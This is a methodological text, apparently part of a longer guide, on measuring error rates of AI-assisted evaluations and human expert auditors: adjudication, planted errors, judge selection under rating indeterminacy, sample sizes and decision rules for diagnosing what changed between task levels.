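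A fallible adjudicator can make the evaluation look less accurate than it is. Suppose the evaluation's error rate *a* is 5%, the expert's error rate *e* is 15%, the adjudicator errs on 5% of items, and all errors are independent. Fewer than 1% of the agreements are wrong, but the adjudicator will reject nearly 6% of them, mostly by mistake. Adding the evaluation errors the adjudicator finds among the discrepancies gives an estimate of 9.5% for *a*. This equals the discrepancy rate between an evaluation and an expert who each err 5% of the time, because the adjudicator is in effect another, more accurate auditor.

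The team can remove most of these false alarms by counting an agreement as wrong only if a second adjudicator independently confirms the error. If the second adjudicator also errs on 5% of items, the two would together reject about 1.1% of the agreements in this example, where 0.9% are actually wrong. In the textbook example they would reject about 10.4%, where 11.3% are wrong. This takes little extra work because the second adjudicator reviews only the agreements that the first rejects.

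Some researchers re-examine only the cases with conflicting results and add a statistical correction. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19*, a British trial, compared rapid tests with a laboratory test. For patients whose results conflicted, the team built a fuller reference from antibody tests, further laboratory tests and records of hospital stays and deaths. Separately, it adjusted the rapid tests' estimated accuracy using prior beliefs about the laboratory test's error rates. The fuller reference still misses infections that both tests missed, and the adjustment depends on the prior beliefs.

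### When to show adjudicators the AI's reasoning

An adjudicator who knows which items are discrepancies may check the agreements less carefully, so the team should mix the two without labels. The harder decision is whether to show the adjudicator the AI-assisted verdict and the argument for it.

Hiding the AI system's material from the adjudicator protects the adjudicator's independence. The crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' study moved strongly towards GPT-4's labels after seeing them. But an adjudicator who never sees the material may miss a decisive fact. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues supports a compromise, in which the adjudicator sees the search results and quotations but not the AI system's reasoning or verdict.

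The team can get most of both benefits by revealing the material in stages. The expert first judges the item from the original sources, and the team saves that verdict and the reasons for it. The expert then sees the evidence the AI system collected, such as passages, calculations and test results, and may revise the verdict. The team shows the AI-assisted verdict and the other expert's opinion last. For each revision, the expert writes down the fact or step that prompted it.

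*r* and the Dawid–Skene model both assume that the raters worked separately, so they should be calculated from the first verdicts. The final verdicts, given after discussion, make the better reference. Krause and colleagues could calculate each specialist's accuracy because they had kept the grades from before the discussion. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* kept only the agreed readings, so it could not calculate this.

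Experts who revise their verdicts to match the evaluation may be correcting their own mistakes or adopting the evaluation's. If they do this on 6% of items, the discrepancy rate falls by 6 points either way. To find out which is happening, the team can show experts a deliberately wrong AI verdict on some items with known answers and count how often they abandon a correct verdict for it. If they often do, the team should base its reference on the verdicts experts gave before seeing the AI's.

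### Planted errors

A team can also create items with known answers by putting errors into good outputs. Saunders and colleagues did this to test whether AI critiques help people find flaws. Each labeler wrote an honest summary of some aspect of a text, then a misleading one with a flaw that would be hard to detect, and recorded what the flaw was. Other labelers then listed every flaw they could find in the summaries, and half of them saw eight critiques from an AI model while they worked.

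People who saw the critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The models date from 2022, and current ones would presumably do better, but the method is still useful. Because the team knew what the planted flaws were, it could tell that people with assistance still missed more than half of them.

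This calculation isn't possible with natural flaws. When the summaries came from the AI model itself, labelers criticised 54% of them without assistance and 78% with it. Their average rating was also lower with assistance, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Nobody knew how many of the summaries really had flaws, so the 78% could have been too low or too high.

Saunders and colleagues worried that labelers with assistance might accept critiques that merely sounded right, so they asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge each critique. These writers judged 71% of the critiques made with assistance valid, and 73% of those made without it. But labelers with assistance wrote more critiques, including 0.96 valid ones per summary, compared with 0.62 without assistance. These figures imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with assistance and 0.23 without. If one accepted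 critique is enough to reject an output, assistance that helps catch more bad outputs may also cause the evaluation to reject more good ones.

Planted errors show only how often an evaluation accepts bad outputs, so the team also needs outputs it knows are good to measure how often the evaluation rejects those. If the team also mixes both kinds into the auditors' work, it can measure the auditors' two error rates on the same items.

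The result applies to ordinary items only to the extent that planted flaws resemble natural ones. Suppose a team plants 200 errors and the evaluation catches 140, so it wrongly accepts 30%. If 20% of ordinary outputs are bad and their flaws are equally easy to spot, wrong acceptances add 6 percentage points to the evaluation's error rate. If the evaluation catches only half of the natural flaws, they add 10. Planting more errors would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not show how often the evaluation misses natural flaws.

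Planted flaws can be easier or harder to notice than natural errors. A crude change, such as a swapped number, may stand out because it contradicts the rest of the text, while a person trying to deceive may produce something subtler than most natural mistakes. The team can compare the types and severity of planted flaws with those that auditors find in ordinary outputs. It can also test the evaluation on natural errors discovered in other ways, such as when a program crashed in use.

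Planted errors will still differ from natural ones, because people can't plant an error they don't recognise as one. Pharmacists who learned an outdated dose limit will plant doses above that limit, but not doses that are wrong only under the new one. The team can therefore learn little from planted errors about the shared misconceptions that make the Dawid–Skene model's estimates wrong. Saunders and colleagues had a version of this problem, because their critic learned from the same pool of labelers who planted the flaws and judged the critiques.

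### Answers that software can check

For some tasks, the team can compute the right verdict. Saunders and colleagues also tested their models on adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words, and solving logic puzzles in which the model had to find values that make a formula true. In each case, a short program can check both the answer and any critique of it. A fourth task used reading-comprehension questions whose official answers came from an existing question set, so the answer key could still be wrong.

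Checks like these are easy to repeat, and the reference has almost no error. In mathematics, a proof checker offers similar certainty for much harder problems, though a person must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. A team can use items checked in these ways to measure how often its auditors are wrong and how often two auditors make the same mistake. These two rates are the missing inputs for the corrections to *a*.

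The weakness of items with computable answers is that they are rarely like the rest. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote critiques that people more often found helpful when the task was summarisation. On tasks with computable answers, they found a less consistent trend and saw no strong reason to think it was a general rule. An auditor who errs on 2% of arithmetic problems may err far more often on legal arguments. Computed items are most useful when they come from the same field as the audit, such as dose calculations in a pharmacists' audit, but even then they cover only the part of the work that a program can check.

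### Items with more than one defensible verdict

All these methods assume that a true verdict exists. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when it doesn't in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A comment may be toxic in one culture and harmless in another, or an instruction may have two reasonable readings. A later version of the paper calls this *rating indeterminacy*. Most studies nevertheless make each rater pick a single answer (forced choice). The alternative is to let the rater mark every answer that seems reasonable (a *response set*).

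Forcing experts to choose a single verdict can make them seem to make more mistakes than they do. If a fifth of the items allow either verdict and two experts each pick one at random, they will disagree on 10% of all items without either making a mistake. The formula for *r* would put their error rate at about 5%.

Choosing an AI judge by its agreement with experts can lead a team to pick the wrong one. Suppose a fifth of the items are ambiguous, and cautious experts always mark them "incorrect". One judge marks those items "correct" and is right about everything else. Another marks them "incorrect", as the experts do, but errs on 10% of the clear items. The first judge disagrees with the experts on 20% of all items and the second on only 8%, so the team will pick the second, although every verdict from the first was defensible.

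To see how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments that people had already rated. One of the human answers combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so some who chose it might also have accepted "toxic". The team didn't know how many, so they recalculated the results for different proportions.

When the proportion was 20% or less, the usual method, which picks the judge that best matches the majority of raters, chose the best judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5. At 30%, the best judge was Mistral Small, which agreed with the human raters 84% of the time on whether to block a comment. The usual method still chose Claude Sonnet 3.5, which agreed with them only 55% of the time, a relative loss of 34%.

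That 34% therefore depends on an assumption about people's unstated opinions. Guerdan and colleagues defend it by noting that the two models that best matched the human ratings gave proportions of 32% and 44% when they rated the comments. But the other three gave 4% to 11%, and none of these figures comes from people. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), is broader, covering 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports a loss of up to 31%. The 34% and 31% are both worst cases, so a typical team should expect to lose less.

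The first version also includes simulations relevant to the cost of an audit. When raters had an extra "maybe" option for ambiguous items, one rating per item was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without that option. Raters' random mistakes had little effect on which judge came out best, but a large effect on estimates of how common toxic comments were. An audit has to account for those mistakes because it estimates a rate.

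An audit sheet could offer "correct", "incorrect" and "either is defensible". The question about the spoken agreement to sell a house belongs in the last group until someone specifies the country. The team should report these items separately, because counting them as matches would overstate the evaluation's accuracy, and counting them as discrepancies would treat ambiguity in the question as an evaluation error.

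Tired auditors may choose "either is defensible" to avoid hard items, so the sheet also needs a separate "I can't tell" answer. An auditor who chooses "either is defensible" should have to write down both readings of the question and the verdict that follows from each. If a second expert finds one reading untenable, the item has a true verdict and goes back into the audit.

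## Designing the audit and reading a change between levels

To explain a change between levels, an audit has to measure the share of unclear questions as well as *d* and *r*, and it has to establish the true verdict on some items. Each part of the following plan removes a different confusion:

| Part of the plan | Confusion it removes |
|---|---|
| A random sample of items at every level | Mistaking a change in the choice of items for a change in error rates |
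| The same auditors at every level | Mistaking a change of staff for harder items |
| Verdicts given without seeing the AI-assisted verdict or another auditor's | Mistaking copying for accuracy |
| Two verdicts on a random subset, and three on a few items | Blaming the evaluation for auditors' errors, or the reverse |
| Common reference items in every round | Mistaking harder items for auditors who have become less reliable |
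| An "unclear question" option | Counting defective items as errors |
| Adjudication of some discrepancies and some agreements | Mistaking shared errors for accuracy |

If the timetable allows, the team should mix items from different levels in one batch without marking which level each came from, so that tiredness or a new instruction affects every level equally.

The audit should also pair auditors at random. With five auditors and 600 items judged twice, each auditor judges about 240 items and overlaps with every colleague on about 60. Suppose one auditor errs on 25% of items and the others on 5%. That auditor disagrees with colleagues 27.5% of the time, while the others disagree with each other 9.5% of the time. The overall disagreement rate, *r*, is 16.7%, which looks like a general decline until the team breaks it down by pair.

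The team slips some reference items, which have adjudicated verdicts, into every round. If auditors still err on 5% of these while *r* rises on the new items, they judge as well as before and the new items are harder. If their error rate on the reference items also rises to 15%, the auditors or their instructions have changed. With 100 reference verdicts per round, that rise is about 2.4 standard errors. Auditors may remember the items, so the team should draw different ones from the same pool each round.

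A third expert verdict on a few items lets the team test the fit of the Dawid–Skene model. If the experts come from a common pool, the verdicts give seven independent frequencies for estimating five unknowns, leaving two for the test.

### What each pattern suggests

Suppose *d* and *r* were both 9.5% at the first level, so that the evaluation and the auditors each erred on 5% of items. The table gives possible results at the second level. The estimates of *a* and *e* assume that all errors are independent, that they are equally common on good and bad outputs, and that the auditors are equally accurate. The last column gives another way the same figures could arise if an assumption failed.

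| *d* | *r* | Estimated *a* | Estimated *e* | First reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 9.5% | 5% | 5% | Nothing changed | The evaluation and the experts all make the same new errors |
| 18.5% | 9.5% | 15% | 5% | The evaluation got worse | The experts share a misconception |
| 18.5% | 25.5% | 5% | 15% | The auditors got worse | The evaluation also got worse, but repeats some of the auditors' errors |
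| 25.5% | 25.5% | 15% | 15% | Both got worse | About 40% of the questions are unclear |
| 18.5% | 18.5% | 10% | 10% | Both got somewhat worse | About 22% of the questions are unclear |
| 18.5% | 4% | 17% | 2% | The evaluation got worse and the auditors improved | The auditors conferred or used the same shortcut |
| 9.5% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 8.5% | The evaluation improved and the auditors got worse | The evaluation and the experts share errors |
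| 9.5% | 18% | Below zero | 10% | None | Shared errors, auditors who saw the AI-assisted verdicts, or chance |

The figures for unclear questions assume that the evaluation and the auditors each pick a verdict at random on those questions and still err on 5% of the rest.

In the last four rows, the team should adjudicate before drawing any conclusion. In the second and third rows, it can draw a conclusion first but should adjudicate before acting on it.

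Adjudicating a few well-chosen items is often enough. In the second row, both experts would contradict the evaluation on about 27 of 200 items with two verdicts. The evaluation is wrong on nearly all 27 if it got worse, but on only about 8 if the experts share a misconception, as the two pharmacists did.

The row with *r* at 15.5% needs a different sample, drawn from items on which the evaluation and both experts agree. Almost none of these shared answers would be wrong if the first reading were right, whereas about 8.5% would be wrong if the AI system had learned the experts' mistakes from their textbooks. In that second case, a sample of 100 would contain eight or nine errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 7,000.

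Medical research also supports adjudicating a sample instead of relying on a statistical model alone. *Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, warns that estimates based on a few tests and a couple of hundred patients can be severely biased. It recommends collecting gold-standard results for some patients when the model fits poorly, and suggests that doing so for even 20% of them can help. Without a gold standard, the required sample can be very large. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* planned a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle using the Hui–Walter method, and calculated that 50,000 samples would estimate a sensitivity of 70% only to within about 5 percentage points.

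### How many items need a second verdict

The standard error of *r* depends on *m*, the number of items with two verdicts:

standard error of *r* = √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *m*)

When *r* is 25.5%, its standard error is 6.2 percentage points with 50 items and 3.1 with 200. To compare two levels, the team also has to allow for the standard error at the first level, where *r* was 9.5%. With 50 items at each level, the standard error of the difference is 7.4 points, so the gap of 16 points is 2.15 standard errors. With 200 items at each level, the gap is 4.3 standard errors.

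An audit with 50 items per level would miss a tripling of the auditors' error rate about 42% of the time. The true gap would be 2.15 standard errors, only slightly above the usual threshold of 1.96, and the observed gap will vary around it. About 85 items per level would reduce the risk of a miss to 20%.

The team mainly wants to know about *a*, which depends on both *d* and *r*. For large samples,

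variance of *a* ≈ variance of *d* / (1 − 2*r*) + [(1 − 2*a*) / (2(1 − 2*r*))]² × variance of *r*

The true variance is a little smaller when *d* and *r* come partly from the same items, and the next table allows for this. The team audits 1,000 items at each level and gives some of them to a second auditor. All figures are standard errors in percentage points.

| Items with two verdicts, per level | *r*, at 25.5% | Change in *a*, if the evaluation got worse | Change in *a*, if the auditors got worse |
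|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Showing that the evaluation's error rate didn't rise takes more items than showing that it did. If the rate really rose by 10 points, 50 items with two verdicts each would usually be enough to detect it, because the auditors are still accurate and the rise is three standard errors. If the auditors got worse instead, the true change in *a* is zero, but with 50 items the 95% interval runs from about −12 to +12 points, so the team can't rule out the 10-point rise it was worried about. With 200 items, the interval is about ±6 points, which rules out a rise of 10 points but not one of 5.

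A finding of "no significant change" is weak evidence that nothing changed. Fiedler gives a similar warning to teams that want to reuse one calibration of an AI judge for several models. They should measure the difference in Youden's *J* between models. A confidence interval that includes zero is necessary for reuse but not sufficient. On mathematics questions, one judge's interval ran from −0.253 to 0.016, which includes zero but also includes differences large enough to distort a comparison badly. Before the audit, the team should decide how large a rise in *a* would matter, and clear the evaluation only if the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below that figure.

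These standard errors treat each verdict as independent, although a few auditors give all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the problems this can cause by resampling real human ratings to simulate comparisons between two models. In one version they drew new raters for every item, and in the other they kept the same raters across items, so each rater's habits carried over.

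One simulation drew on 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety. With 5,000 simulated ratings, the *p*-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the raters changed with every item and 0.045 when they stayed the same. On a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping raters together within batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

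These tasks were subjective, so raters' habits probably differ more than pharmacists' do. Still, a team with four auditors should not treat 1,000 verdicts as if they came from 1,000 people. Using the same auditors at both levels helps, because a habit that affects both equally largely cancels out of the comparison. If the team bootstraps its intervals (repeatedly resampling its own data), it should resample auditors as well as items. With only four or five auditors, the intervals will still be rough, and the conclusion applies more to those auditors than to experts in general.

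### Testing many levels

If a team compares five later levels with the first and tests both *a* and *r* each time, it runs ten tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then needs a *p*-value below 0.005, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.8 standard errors.

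The 2.15 standard errors from 50 items no longer pass the threshold, but the 4.3 from 200 items still do. To detect the rise in *r* from 9.5% to 25.5% four times out of five, the team now needs about 144 items with two verdicts at each level instead of 85. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real changes, because it applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest *p*-value and relaxes it for each of the next ones.

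Comparing each level only with the one before can miss a slow decline. If *a* rises by 2 points at each of five steps, no single step may stand out, but the total rise is 10 points. The first level is therefore the better baseline, and it should have a larger sample because every comparison depends on it.

### More items or more verdicts per item

An expert's second verdict on one item costs about as much as a first verdict on another, and several studies recommend labeling new items instead. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. They also checked by computer nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, label quality and budget, and one label per item was consistently best.

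For comparing two classifiers with a fixed number of labels, it is generally better to label more items once than fewer items three times, because label errors shrink the observed gap between the classifiers but don't usually reverse it. If each label is right 85% of the time, taking the majority of three labels makes the expected gap about 1.26 times as large. Labelling three times as many items reduces the sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a larger improvement. This can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, or if new items are expensive to obtain.

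*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings. Rankings of systems were more stable when people rated *n* documents once each than when they rated half as many twice each.

Other work finds that whether to add items or ratings per item depends on what the team measures. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between a model that matched human responses and a slightly worse one. On a set of comments rated for offensiveness, accuracy against the majority vote needed 2,500 ratings in total, at two per item, to tell the two models apart. A measure that compares the whole spread of human opinion needed 1,000 ratings, but at 140 per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that some measures benefit more from extra items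 and others from extra ratings per item.

Korn and Welty (2026) summarise this work for a general audience in *Building better AI benchmarks* and say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. That is good advice for a team studying the range of opinion, but their own results favour using more items when the goal is accuracy.

All these studies test which of two models is better, and label errors that affect both models equally often do no harm to that comparison. An audit, however, has to measure the label errors themselves. If each item has only one verdict, adding more items will not reveal *r*.

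The same assumptions determine the best split for an audit. Each design below uses 1,200 expert verdicts per level, and the figures are again standard errors of the change in *a*, in percentage points.

| Design at each level | If the evaluation got worse | If the auditors got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 items, one verdict each | No estimate | No estimate |
| 1,000 items, 200 of them with two verdicts | 2.0 | 3.3 |
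| 600 items, two verdicts each | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 400 items, three verdicts each | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Collecting two verdicts on every item is the best of these designs, especially when the auditors have become less reliable, and it also needs fewer AI-assisted evaluations. Collecting a second verdict on a random subset makes more sense when the team already has a large single-verdict audit, or wants a precise *d* for comparing versions of the evaluation at one level. Collecting three verdicts on every item reduces precision somewhat, so it makes sense only for the small subset that tests the model's assumptions.

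### Sampling by confidence

The team can also get more from each verdict by using the AI system's confidence to choose items. Choi and colleagues tested this on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. They sorted a model's answers into groups (strata) by its stated confidence, drew a random sample from each, and weighted each group's accuracy by its share of all answers. The estimate is sound even if the model is overconfident, because confidence only determines the groups. Stratifying helps if the groups differ in accuracy.

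They then simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 labels, the typical error (root mean square) depended heavily on how they divided the labels:

| Division of 200 labels | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 4.56 |
| In proportion to each group's size | 2.46 |
| Best possible (Neyman) division, using the true spread within each group | 2.41 |

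A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. With proportional division, 200 labels gave the precision of about 250 random ones, but with equal division they gave the precision of only about 75. The model was highly confident about most of its answers, so equal division put most of the labels in small groups that hardly affected the total.

Neyman division gives more labels to groups that are large and have a mix of right and wrong answers. A real team doesn't know that mix in advance. Choi and colleagues describe a two-stage version that starts with ten labels per group and uses them to decide how to divide the rest. Simply pooling the two stages can bias the estimate, so the calculation has to keep them separate. Since even perfect knowledge of the mix reduced the error by only 0.05 points here, proportional division is the sensible default.

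An audit can group items by the evaluation's confidence in its verdict, provided the team weights both *d* and *r* by each group's share of the items. Suppose 90% of items have high-confidence verdicts and a *d* of 5%, while the other 10% have low-confidence verdicts and a *d* of 50%. The overall *d* is 9.5%, but a team that audits equal numbers from the two groups and doesn't weight the results will report 27.5%. The team must also calculate the weights separately for each level, because the low-confidence group will probably grow as the tasks get harder.

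Choi and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge could replace some of the human labels. They had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model. For each pair, they compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate the judge with the number needed to audit the model directly at the same precision. Calibration needed fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark whose questions include images.

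A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether using it reduced the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but calibrating it took four times as many labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 judged the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, correctly 89% of the time, and calibrating it took about 31% fewer labels than a direct audit. When most answers are right, a judge can be accurate overall and still miss many of the wrong ones.

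The calculation favoured the judges by assuming unlimited free verdicts and calibration sets with the ideal mix of right and wrong answers, which a team could assemble only by labeling extra items. But it used the Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI++ would probably have saved more. When Choi and colleagues included the cost of running the judge, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. Expert verdicts on long or technical work will usually cost more than that, so the number of labels matters more than the price of computing.

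These experiments used answer keys as the human labels, so an expert panel would do worse than the reported figures. A direct audit is usually the better use of a team's next 200 verdicts.

### Deciding what to do

The team should set its rules, including the smallest rise in *a* that would matter, before it sees the results. It can then work through these steps.

1. **Check the audit.** Confirm that the sample was random, that auditors worked independently and that *a* is not below zero by more than chance allows. If any of these checks fails, find the cause before going further.

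2. **Withdraw defective items.** An item should leave the calculation when a second expert confirms that it is unclear, or when adjudicators find that it has no single true verdict. If the answer key is wrong, correct it and keep the item. The same rule must apply at every level, and the report should give the share withdrawn. Disagreement alone is not a reason to withdraw an item. A team that removed every item on which its auditors differed would reduce *r* to zero, make its experts look perfect and count all the remaining discrepancies against the evaluation.

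3. **Estimate the changes.** Calculate the change in *a* and *r* from the first level, with intervals that allow for the number of tests. Repeat the calculation with plausible amounts of shared error.

4. **Adjudicate.** Send adjudicators a random sample of the items on which both experts contradict the evaluation, of those on which the experts differ, and of those on which all three agree. Weight the results by the size of each group to get a second estimate of *a*.

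5. **Blame the evaluation** if the interval for the change in *a* lies above zero, adjudicators uphold the experts on most items where both contradict the evaluation, and the adjudicated estimate of *a* has also risen. The team should stop using this level's verdicts to help judge the next one until it has repaired the evaluation.

6. **Retrain or replace auditors** if *r* has risen, the interval for *a* excludes any rise that matters, and adjudicators mostly side with the evaluation. The reference items show which remedy fits. If errors on them have risen for everyone, the instructions or working conditions need attention. If one person accounts for the rise, retrain that person first and replace them if it doesn't help. If errors on the reference items are steady, the new items are beyond the auditors' expertise or need more time, and retraining in the old material would achieve little.

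7. **Act on both** if *a* and *r* have each risen and adjudicators find many errors on both sides. Fix the auditing first, since the team will need reliable auditors to tell whether the repaired evaluation is better.

8. **Report that the data cannot decide** if the interval for *a* includes both no change and a rise that matters, if plausible amounts of shared error reverse the conclusion, or if the adjudicators can't agree. The report should give the whole range and say what would narrow it, such as 150 more second verdicts or a specialist from outside the auditors' field of training.

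Replacing a weak auditor can also waste information. Li found that when some answers were known, keeping every AI judge and calibrating the whole panel gave better probabilities than keeping the most accurate few. On one benchmark with 174 judges, keeping only the best five roughly doubled the prediction error (log loss), from 0.006 to 0.013. This is a reason to keep the verdicts a poor auditor has already given and let the Dawid–Skene model weight them. It doesn't justify paying that auditor for more, because human verdicts cost far more than a judge model's.

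While the result is unclear, the team still has to decide whether to build the next level. The safer course is to treat the doubtful level as unverified and have experts check any of its verdicts that the next level depends on.
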